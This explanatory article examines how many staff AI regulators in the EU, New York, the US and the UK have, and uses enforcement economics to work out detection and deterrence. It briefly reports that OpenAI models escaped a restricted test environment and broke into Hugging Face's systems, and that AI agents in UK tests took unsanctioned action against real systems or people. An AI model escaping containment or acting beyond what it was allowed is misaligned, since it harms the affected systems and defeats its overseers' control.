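# How Much a Small AI Regulator Can Enforce: Staff Numbers, Regulated Companies and Backstops

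## Who enforces AI rules, and how small are these offices?

AI regulators are public bodies that check whether companies obey laws on artificial intelligence and act against those that do not. They are new. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models only since 2 August 2026. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many kinds of task. New York State's law on the largest developers, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither the US federal government nor the United Kingdom has passed a comparable law, though both run institutes that test new models with the developers' consent.

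Most of these offices are small. The Brussels office has about seventy people working on enforcement for the whole EU, and the New York office made its first full-time hire in September 2026. That may well be too few, but it depends largely on how many companies there are to check and who else is checking them.

The *regulated population* is everything a rule covers, which may be companies, models, sites or chips. Its size can vary widely within a single statute. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to a handful of developers, while its rules on AI in recruitment will apply to any employer in the EU that uses software to rank job applicants.

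*Enforcement capacity* is how much checking, investigating and sanctioning an office can do in a year. Headcount is the usual measure, but it is a rough one because an office also needs staff who can test a model and the legal right to see it. *Coverage* is the share of regulated companies that the office inspects in a year, so an office that inspects 20 out of 200 companies has 10 percent coverage.

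The office must leave whatever it does not inspect to *backstops*, meaning anything outside its own inspections that finds or punishes violations, such as whistleblowers, auditors, courts and other agencies. The Commission's AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints from citizens and businesses, for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Some rules can be enforced without the office acting first. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and individuals can take violations straight to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

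### What an AI inspector does

An AI inspector's work is mostly reading documents. On 29 August 2026, four weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers and usually the first step of an investigation. One set of questions asked how developers secure their models, have outsiders evaluate them and monitor them once they are on the market. The other went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

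An official learns from such answers what a company has chosen to write down. Checking whether it is true is a separate job and costs more. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the means to verify those declarations, for instance on how much computing power a developer used and what its tests found.

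Testing the model is one way to verify. The AI Office can demand access through an API (the interface through which a customer's software sends queries to a model) or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Those experts might run the same kinds of test as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has done this work for longer than the AI Office has had its powers. Some of the institute's tests measure what a model can do. In red-teaming, testers attack the model to make it misbehave. Uplift studies compare what people can do with and without the model. Other tests probe the safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.

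Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told reporters that advanced models are becoming harder to assess and that the work requires a high level of expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her staff had therefore sent companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should proceed, along with the questions.

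Before it demands access to a model, the AI Office may also question the developer about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. Christoph's list of powers over model developers does not include visits to premises, which are standard in factory and restaurant inspections. Visits matter more for AI hardware, where an official may need to check whether a chip is in the building where its buyer said it would be.

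### The offices in late 2026

The EU AI Office is the largest body with legal powers over developers. In July 2026 a Commission official put its staff at 145 in six teams, with 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Other counts differ by a few people, which is too little to matter here. Politis gives 71 for the two teams together, and Stan (2026) gives 36 for the evaluation unit (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit employed over 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). About half of the office does not work on enforcement, because the remaining teams promote AI research, innovation and uptake in fields such as health (European Commission,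 *European AI Office*).

The office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also oversees AI systems that developers build on their own models, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Its mandate has a gap that more staff would not fix. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act on the breach, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

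New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, is at the other end of the scale. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a former general counsel at a compliance-software company. Governor Kathy Hochul announced his appointment as deputy director for the RAISE Act on 21 September 2026. Staff at DIGIT's parent agency, the state's Department of Financial Services, were already preparing for the law, and more full-time hires were due to follow within months, the local broadcaster WRFA reported. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million to carry out the Act, including staff and computer systems, but in September the administration had not said how large the office would become, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*.

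DIGIT will mainly collect information from developers and the public. Large frontier developers, roughly the companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the biggest models, must register with it, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send it a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. Two other bodies will share the work. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help review the developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. On 17 November the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced her own unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce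 RAISE Act* (2026).

The US federal government has no AI regulator. It has an evaluation centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The AP also reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to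 White House*. Some critics fear political interference with the results, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money.

The UK AI Security Institute is better funded. If the Associated Press comparison holds, its budget is around $80 million a year, and in October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute describes itself as a research organisation within a government department. Companies choose which models to submit, and the most important companies are American. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October that the institute had recently regained access to major US models before their release, which implies that it had lost access for a while. The institute therefore has to stay on good terms with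 the companies it tests, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The government's autumn plans did little to change this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told ITPro that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

| Office | Staff | Budget | Powers | Whom it oversees |
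|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, of whom 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (July 2026) | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand documents and access to models, order changes and fine | Providers of general-purpose AI models, and some AI systems |
| DIGIT (New York) | First full-time hire in September 2026; help from Department of Financial Services staff | $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act | Registers developers, receives incident reports and risk assessments; the Attorney General has a separate enforcement unit | Large frontier developers |
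| CAISSI (US federal) | No permanent director | $10 million a year | Tests models; companies take part voluntarily | Nobody |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | — | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Tests models that companies choose to submit | Nobody |

### Offices that can compel and offices that can only test

The bodies in this table with more money do not have more power. The British institute has a far larger budget than CAISSI or DIGIT but cannot oblige anyone to do anything. This lack of power is normal. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, but not the US or China. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on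 what it finds.

Governments have tended to build the capacity to examine AI before requiring companies to submit to examination, and have sometimes put off that requirement indefinitely. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on testing or verifying AI, of which only six are binding law. Ninety allow or require the company to assess itself, while thirty allow an independent third party to do it. Another 23 set up institutes, testing programmes and similar measures without requiring anyone to be tested.

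The survey records the powers that an office holds on paper, but not whether it has the people or money to use them. The AI Office could therefore rarely test anything and still get a top mark. The survey may also understate the influence of bodies without formal powers in Japan. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

The UK institute tests AI models but has no power to make developers change them in response to what it finds. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An office that only read company filings might not have learned of these cases. The institute tests models before their release, when the AI Act generally exempts developers' own testing, so it can examine them earlier than an office with stronger legal powers,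 but only as long as the companies allow it.

### The same headcount against two populations

Suppose the 72 people in the AI Office's two enforcement teams can spend half their time on inspections and the other half on guidance, complaints and meetings. At 44 working weeks a year, the office has 36 × 44 = 1,584 person-weeks a year for inspections.

Divided among a dozen developers, this is 132 person-weeks each, or three inspectors per developer all year round. Three people can read everything a company files, repeat some of its tests and notice when its answers are inconsistent with the previous quarter's. Three may be too few for a company that releases a new model every few months, but every developer would be covered.

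Suppose the same staff oversaw 10,000 deployers, the AI Act's term for organisations that use an AI system in their own work. If a fairly brief inspection took three people four weeks, or 12 person-weeks, the office could complete 132 a year. That would cover 1.3 percent of deployers, so the average deployer could expect an inspection about once in 76 years. Doubling the staff would reduce the interval to 38 years, which would still worry few managers.

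The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, but from 2 December 2027 the Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to AI in recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education and several other fields, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists recruitment software that these duties may cover, including tools that screen CVs, rank candidates or evaluate job interviews.

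National authorities, rather than the AI Office, will supervise most of these companies, and in many countries they have barely begun. Member states had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact for the Act, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had entries for eight of the 27, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). EU lawmakers gave delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Many of the authorities that do exist are older regulators with a new task. Germany has made its Federal Network Agency the central authority and left AI in banking and insurance to the financial supervisor, BaFin. These agencies already have staff and experience, but they also have a full load of other work.

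An office can sometimes reduce the number of companies it has to deal with by going to those that lead people to a product rather than those that make it. When the ban on non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to send requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps away from users, The Brussels Times reported. The makers of such apps may be numerous and hard to find, but the stores and search engines that lead people to them are few and already known to the Commission.

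## How does staff size set the chance of being caught?

An office that inspects 10 percent of companies in a year will catch fewer than 10 percent of the violators, because an inspector can spend weeks at a company that is breaking the law and still miss the violation. The chance of finding a violation depends on both how many companies the office inspects and how much its inspections uncover.

Coverage follows from the number of staff:

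c = s × k / N

Here s is the number of inspectors, k is the number of inspections each of them completes in a year, and N is the regulated population. The *detection probability*, p, is coverage multiplied by q, the chance that an inspection of a violator reveals the violation:

p = c × q

The formula assumes that the office picks companies at random. An office with good tips will do better.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from data protection. An auditor has time to check 8 of a company's 20 controls, the safeguards it must keep in working order, and spots a fault in a control it checks 80 percent of the time. Coverage is 8/20, or 0.4, so the chance of catching a given fault in one audit is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The chance of missing it is 0.68 in one audit and 0.68³, or 0.31, in three yearly audits, so the auditor has a 69 percent chance of finding it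 within three years.

That last figure holds only if each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault. This assumption is reasonable when inspectors miss a fault through bad luck, such as by opening the wrong files, but too optimistic when they have no way to detect it. For example, an office that cannot measure how much computing power a developer used will accept the same false number every year.

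The formula alone does not support the example's stated lesson that better or better-targeted audits matter more than additional auditors, because doubling either c or q has the same effect on p. In the example, flawless audits would raise the chance of detection from 32 to 40 percent, while checking twice as many controls would raise it to 64 percent. Improving audits is the better use of money when it costs little, as it may with automated checks, or when q is low.

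The chance of being caught can be very low. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites an early White House study of air pollution, which found that 65 percent of industrial sources violated their limits, but only 11 percent of the time. An inspector visiting on a random day would usually have found even a violator within its limits. An AI model that misbehaves only on rare prompts is hard to catch for much the same reason.

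### When breaking the rule pays

Whether a given chance of detection deters a company depends on what it stands to gain and lose. The standard account is from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker, an economist, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this comes down to one line. If g is the gain from the violation and F is the fine, the company complies when

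p × F > g

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) treats a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine as an expected punishment of $100. That will deter a violation worth $90 but not one worth $110.

This version lets the company keep its gain after being caught. If the company forfeits the gain as well, it complies when p × (F + g) > g. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) expresses the same condition as the share of companies an inspector must audit, which is g / [q × (g + F)] in the notation used here. Forfeiture substantially lowers the fine needed only when detection is likely. At p = 0.5 it halves the fine from twice the gain to the gain itself, but at p = 0.05 it lowers the fine only from 20 times the gain to 19 times.

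F can include more than the fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a developer that must remove people's data from a trained model. If an auditor finds that it has not done so properly, the developer pays a fine and must then carry out the removal, which makes the model worse.

In an illustrative example, an office has 35 staff who spend half their time on casework, which gives it 17.5 staff-years of casework a year. A deep review of one company takes 1.5 staff-years, so the office completes about 12 a year. Each review has an even chance of finding a violation (q = 0.5).

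| Companies (N) | Coverage (c) | Detection probability (p) | Fine must exceed | If the gain is €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 50% | 2 × the gain | €20 million |
| 120 | 10% | 5% | 20 × the gain | €200 million |
| 12,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2,000 × the gain | €20 billion |

Doubling the staff to 70 would halve the required fine in the lower two rows, to 10 times and 1,000 times the gain. In the top row, the office could review every company twice. If the second review is independent of the first, detection rises from 50 to 75 percent, because the second would catch half of the violations the first missed. Extra staff change almost nothing in the bottom row. They probably make the most difference in the middle row, where they may lower the required fine to an amount a company can pay.

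*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of how rules affect spending on safety, finds that audits and fines increase that spending. However, it assumes perfect enforcement, which it names as a limitation, and enforcement falls well short of perfect even in the top row of the table.

The table is too pessimistic, however, if many companies obey the law without calculating whether a violation would pay. *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance* (Baris, Gupta and Araral, 2025) reports a laboratory game with 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan, in which participants playing companies complied far more often than the theory predicts. Companies also differ in what compliance costs them. In Heyes's basic model, the compliance rate is the share of companies for which complying costs no more than p × F. Adding some staff therefore brings the companies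 with the lowest costs into compliance first, and those with the most to gain from a violation last.

### Why larger fines cannot replace inspectors

Under Becker's condition, only p × F, the chance of being caught times the fine, matters to a company that is indifferent to risk. In theory, a government could therefore save money by employing very few inspectors and setting very large fines. Becker himself concluded that if offenders are neutral about risk, society loses least by bringing the probability of conviction close to zero and raising the fine to match, because inspectors and courts cost money and fines do not.

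The first obstacle is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Few companies could pay the €20 billion in the table's bottom row, and a fine larger than a company's total assets deters it no more than a fine equal to them. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay what it owes "judgement proof". Heyes cites research on large US corporations that placed their most environmentally risky activities in subsidiaries with few assets, so that the parent would not have to pay fines or damages.

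Statutes also cap fines, and where they don't, political pressure may limit them. Heyes quotes an earlier economist, Winston Harrington, who thought that severe but rarely used penalties "might seem capricious and unfair". This objection is serious for the bottom row, where the office would catch one of every 2,000 violators in a given year and set its fine high enough to account for the other 1,999.

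Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, add that authorities hold back for fear of hurting people who did nothing wrong, and that political forces may protect companies that seem important. Shareholders can then see fines as a cost of doing business. The paper also cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever discovered. At that rate, a fine would have to exceed three times the gain to make fraud unprofitable, even at companies whose accounts outside auditors check every year.

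Stigler argued that if a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Penalties for lesser offences have to leave room for heavier penalties for worse ones, or the worse ones won't be deterred. If an AI law fined a late incident report as heavily as a concealed one, a developer that had missed the deadline would have little reason to report at all.

Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the number of offences usually responded more strongly to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this means that the offenders preferred risk. Corporate boards may behave differently, however, and a risk-averse board would respond more to severity.

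With a ceiling on fines, the formulas can be turned round to give the largest population that an office can deter:

N = s × k × q × F / g

Suppose the 35-person office can in practice collect a fine of at most ten times the gain. It can then deter about 12 × 0.5 × 10 = 60 companies. Deterring 12,000 companies with the same fine would take 2,400 deep reviews a year and about 7,200 staff.

### Finding out whether anyone is breaking the rule

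An office may also inspect to learn whether any violations exist, for instance to tell legislators whether a rule is working. When many companies are regulated, this takes far fewer inspections than deterring violations does.

Suppose that a share v of all items is in breach, where an item may be a company, a model or a chip. One random check finds an item in order with probability 1 − v. The probability that n checks in a row all find items in order is (1 − v)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

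1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

If 1 percent of items are in breach and the office makes 300 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent.

N does not appear in this formula, so the office needs about 300 checks whether there are 12,000 items or 12 million. But deterrence does depend on N. If 1 percent of 12,000 companies are in breach, 300 checks would find three of the 120 violators on average. The office would almost certainly learn that companies were breaking the rule, but each violator would have a 97.5 percent chance of escaping detection that year.

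The calculation assumes a random sample from a complete list, which an AI office may not have. An office with no register of the employers that screen job applicants with AI, for example, cannot sample them at random. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent of one another, which is close to true when the sample is a small part of the population. If there are only a dozen developers, the office should check them all.

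A check can also miss a violation. If each check finds a violation that is present with probability q, v × q replaces v in the formula. When q is one half, the chance from 300 checks falls to 78 percent, and the office needs about 600 checks to get back to 95 percent.

If 300 reliable checks find no breaches, the office can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of items are in breach, but not that there are none. This is reassuring for a labelling rule, but less so for a rule against something that would be disastrous if it happened once.

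The checks also have to take little staff time. At 1.5 staff-years each, 300 deep reviews would occupy the 35-person office for about 26 years. To finish in one year, the office could spend only about two and a half person-weeks on each. Its 12 deep reviews can still reveal a common violation. If one company in five is in breach and a review finds half of the violations, reviewing 12 companies at random has a 72 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

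Without a random sample, an office can badly misjudge compliance from its own records. Regulators usually list a company as compliant unless they have shown that it is not. According to Heyes, the US General Accounting Office estimated in 1979 that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

### Why inspectors should be hard to predict

So far p has been fixed, but companies watch inspectors and adjust, and inspectors adjust in turn. Game theorists have studied this as the *inspection game*, which grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

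The simplest inspection game has one inspector and one passenger on a train. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses it to analyse ticket checks in Munich. If the inspector always checks, the passenger always buys a ticket, so the checks waste money and the inspector stops. The passenger then has no reason to pay, which makes checking worthwhile again. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because the other would exploit it.

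The only stable outcome is for the passenger and the inspector to act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing. The passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare, so the inspector checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. This is Becker's condition again, with the fare as the gain. The inspector is indifferent between checking and not checking when the fines from dodgers just cover the cost of checking, so the share of passengers who dodge equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, the inspector checks 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent travel without a ticket.

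Raising the fine to €120 would halve the rate of checks. In Munich it would also halve the number of fare dodgers, because the transport association keeps the fines and so gains more from each dodger it catches. In the standard game, the inspector's reward does not depend on the fine, so a higher fine reduces inspections but not violations. Theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that in laboratory experiments higher punishments do reduce inspection, but offenders also respond to them more than the theory predicts. A legislature that raises fines should still expect proposals to cut the inspection budget.

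The inspector can do better by committing publicly to an inspection rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to use over a longer period and chooses when to use them at random. If the inspected party can verify the odds, it obeys the law while any inspections remain, because it knows that the inspector will not relax once everyone complies. When the inspections run out, it violates at every remaining opportunity. An office with 12 reviews a year should therefore announce the odds but not the dates, and should avoid letting companies see that it has finished its last review in September. Lukyanov adds that a long silence can itself persuade a company that the inspector lacks capacity.

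Inspections catch much less when companies can foresee them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that files twelve reports, of which an auditor checks four. When the company knew which four, it misreported only in the others and the auditor never caught it, but when the dates were secret the auditor caught it in every run. Munich's ticket inspectors faced the same problem. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half of what they cost, whereas fines and costs balance in the game's stable outcome. Avenhaus suggests one reason is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before checks began.

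Unannounced reviews matter most for violations that a company can fix quickly. A developer that knows a review is coming can improve its security for a month. It cannot change how it trained a model last year, though it may be able to get rid of the records.

Randomising inspections also cannot make up for a lack of inspectors. The game assumes that the inspector can check often enough to deter violations. The office with 12 reviews for 12,000 companies can deter them only if fines exceed 2,000 times the gain from violating. Below that level, every company that weighs the gain against the expected fine will violate, however unpredictable the inspections are.

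### A few deep inspections or many shallow ones

An office with a fixed number of staff can raise q by spending longer on each inspection, but then it completes fewer inspections and c falls. In the game from *Governing AI Forgetting*, for example, the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect, and inspecting more intensively raises both the chance of detection and the cost.

For a given staff and number of companies, the detection probability depends on q, the chance that a review finds a violation, divided by the weeks the review takes. At 44 working weeks a year, the 35-person office has 770 person-weeks for casework. If it regulates 120 companies, it can do about 12 deep reviews of 66 person-weeks each, which gives a detection probability of 5 percent. It could instead spend a little over six person-weeks checking every company, and the detection probability would then equal q for the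 shorter check. That would match the 5 percent from deep reviews if the short check found only one violation in 20, and double it if the check found one in ten.

Short checks should work better than long ones when most violations, such as a missing document or a late report, can be found in the first few weeks. But if a violation can be found only by having experts test the model, a review of the company's filings has no chance of catching it (q = 0), and doing more of these reviews won't help.

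Heyes gives another reason to favour thorough inspections over frequent ones, which is that companies can make themselves harder to inspect. For example, a company can build more legal outlets so that inspectors are more likely to miss an illegal one. In the United States, constitutional limits on searches mean that environmental inspectors must start with remote sensors outside the perimeter fence, so a company can hide its emissions by buying the land around its plant. In Heyes's model, more thorough inspections discourage such spending, while more frequent ones encourage it and can even leave the environment worse off.

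Results from the laboratory game that Baris and colleagues ran also favour thorough inspections. Participants playing inspectors could choose a thorough inspection or a cheap one that detected less, and they chose the cheap one in more than 60 percent of rounds. Thorough inspections raised compliance immediately, but cheap ones did not. A single fine had no significant immediate effect either, although a history of fines had a small effect. Baris and colleagues conclude that a regulator short of capacity gains more from better inspections than from more frequent ones or larger fines.

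The same experiment gives a reason not to go too far in that direction, because the effect of a thorough inspection wore off within about three rounds. An office that does 12 deep reviews a year among 120 companies reviews each one every ten years on average. Laboratory rounds do not correspond to years, but a company that has just been reviewed may reasonably expect to be left alone for a long time.

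## What happens when violations outrun the inspectors?

When an office inspects at random, every company has the same chance of being caught, whatever other companies do. But some violations, such as a missing report, are easy to see, and the office struggles to find time to act on them. Each violator's risk then falls as the number of violators rises, which gives compliant companies a reason to stop complying.

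Suppose an office oversees 100 firms and can sanction ten of them a year. A firm gains 1 by violating the rule and loses 5 if it is sanctioned. The office sees every violation and picks its ten cases at random.

| Violators | Chance of a sanction for each | Expected sanction | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 5 | Complying |
| 25 | 40% | 2 | Complying |
| 50 | 20% | 1 | No difference |
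| 80 | 12.5% | 0.63 | Violating |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5 | Violating |

With the same firms, staff and fines, either full compliance or general violation can be stable. Full compliance is stable because the first firm to break the rule would certainly lose 5 to gain 1. General violation is stable because a firm that began to comply would give up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. The tipping point is 50 violators. If 40 firms violate, each expects to lose 1.25, so some stop, which raises the risk for the rest. If 60 violate, each expects to lose only 0.83, so others join in.

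Kleiman (2005) calls this "enforcement swamping" in *When Brute Force Fails*, a US Department of Justice-funded study of crime control. The tipping point is 50 violators, which is the number of sanctions times the size of each sanction, divided by the gain from violating (10 × 5 / 1). The same formula gave the largest population that random inspections can deter, but here it limits only the number of violators, because firms that comply take up none of the office's time. Ten sanctions a year could keep 1,000 firms in compliance if all of them began by complying. This would be fragile, because if slightly more than 5 percent broke the rules in the same year, the rest would have reason to follow.

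Tax offices face this problem. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022), in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, note that the US tax authority can audit fewer than 1 percent of returns a year, and that the penalty for negligently underreporting income is 20 percent of the unpaid tax. They also relay a warning that threatening people with an audit may work in an experiment on a sample of taxpayers but fail on the whole population, because taxpayers would know that the tax office could not audit everyone.

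The obvious remedy is more staff, though the increase may only need to be temporary. Kleiman imagines 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 to park legally or park illegally and risk a $30 ticket. One ticket-writer can write 100 tickets a day, so when everyone parks illegally the expected fine is $3 and nobody has a financial reason to pay for parking. Four ticket-writers raise the expected fine to $12. As some commuters start paying, the risk rises for those who still park illegally. Eventually one ticket-writer is enough to keep commuters paying, and the other three can move to another car park. In the example with 100 firms, the office would need to raise its capacity from ten sanctions a year to just over 20. Once the firms had adjusted, the number it imposed would fall from ten to none.

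Kleiman thinks ten ticket-writers for a week might be cheaper than four for several months. A commuter who faces a 10 percent risk of a ticket each day learns little from one ticket, but the chance of tickets on two successive days is only one in a hundred, so most people who got them would conclude that something had changed.

### Sanctions in an announced order

Many offices cannot get extra staff, even for a year. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, argue that an office can tip the system into compliance using the staff it has if it stops treating violators equally. The office concentrates on a few violators until they comply, then uses the freed capacity to take on more. Kleiman and Kilmer call this *dynamic concentration*.

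Kleiman's summary of the work, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, explains it with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each expects to lose only $7.50, so both violate. The authorities then announce that they will punish Al if both violate. Al complies, because he would otherwise lose $15 for certain. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he complies too, and the authorities punish nobody.

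The same reasoning works for the 100 firms. The office numbers them and announces that it will sanction violators in that order. Firms 1 to 10 know that they will lose 5 if they violate, whatever anyone else does, so they comply. Firms 11 to 20 can work this out, so they know they are now first in line and comply too. This continues in blocks of ten up to firm 100. Being able to impose ten sanctions is therefore enough to make all 100 firms comply, and the office does not have to impose any of them.

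Real firms may not follow ten steps of reasoning, or may not believe the announcement. Suppose they learn only from their own experience. In the first year the office sanctions firms 1 to 10, which comply from then on because they are still at the top of the list. In the second year it sanctions firms 11 to 20. After six years and 60 sanctions, 40 violators remain, few enough that even a lottery would deter them. If the office had used a lottery from the start, it would have imposed the same 60 sanctions, but all 100 firms would still gain from violating.

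Kleiman and Kilmer also ran computer simulations, which support the result without assuming that anyone calculates so carefully. *Crime - punishment simulator*, a program by the MathWorks user samil, reproduces the set-up from Kleiman's later book, in which a probation officer can punish at most eight violators a week. Each probationer becomes more likely to break the rules after getting away with a violation and less likely after being punished.

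Almost any order of enforcement will work in principle. Kleiman suggests that the ticket-writer could start from the front of the car park or from the lowest licence plate, as long as drivers can find out their place in the order. In a laboratory version of the tax problem, Chassang and colleagues found that an order of priority raised more money than random enforcement only when participants received updates on their effective rank, which moved up as people ahead of them settled. An office that works down a list should therefore publish its progress as well as the list.

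Under their theory, the order works less well when some taxpayers cannot pay whatever the threat, because they have no money or because the office has billed the wrong person. Every such case uses up capacity. If the office can act against 10 percent of taxpayers and 20 percent cannot pay, the order controls only the first half of the list. Among the 100 firms, the office would spend its ten sanctions on the ten firms in the first 50 that were unable to comply. The other 50 would expect this and violate. That makes 60 violators, so the office would need a few extra sanctions to get below the tipping point.

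A lottery would work better than an order of priority if the other 80 firms were already complying. Only 20 would be in breach, and each would face an even chance of losing 5, which is enough to deter the others from violating. An order of priority can therefore end widespread violation, but it may not be the best way to keep firms compliant afterwards.

The office should also start with companies that have the staff and money to comply, rather than with a failing start-up that will never produce its paperwork. This would apply to AI the ranking that Chassang and colleagues derive for taxpayers, which puts first those who owe a lot and are likely to pay if pressed.

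### What warnings can and cannot do

Announcing an order also serves as a warning. Kleiman advises putting up the signs a day before the extra ticket-writers arrive. If nobody believes the signs, the authorities have lost only what the signs cost, and drivers will be more likely to believe the next ones. If at least 90 percent of the commuters believe them, the original ticket-writer can ticket everyone who still breaks the rule.

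Kleiman advises against issuing the warning without the means to back it up, tempting as that is, because a threat that an agency fails to carry out weakens its later threats and those of other agencies. How much capacity is enough is partly a matter of judgement. A promise to ticket every car is a bluff if the agency can ticket only 10 percent of them, but it may not be if the agency can ticket 70 percent and the warning is likely to deter the other 30 percent.

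Warnings can also come after a violation. In *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003), the regulator tells a violator to stop and drops the case if it does. Firms misread forms and miss deadlines, and if enough of them did so at once, their mistakes could use up the regulator's capacity and push a fully compliant industry into widespread violation. A warning lets honest firms correct themselves, so the regulator can keep its sanctions for those that continue. Such mistakes are likely under AI law because it is new and companies are still learning what it requires.

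Agencies rely heavily on warnings, but Delcianna Winders found almost no published data on whether they work, according to an article abstract in Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?* A company that expects a warning without a penalty also has less reason to comply before the warning arrives.

### When the office cannot see the violations

Dynamic concentration depends on the office knowing which firms are complying. Once firms 1 to 10 comply, the office moves on to other firms. If it can only tell whether a firm is complying by inspecting it, it has to keep inspecting the first ten, because they would notice if it stopped and start violating again.

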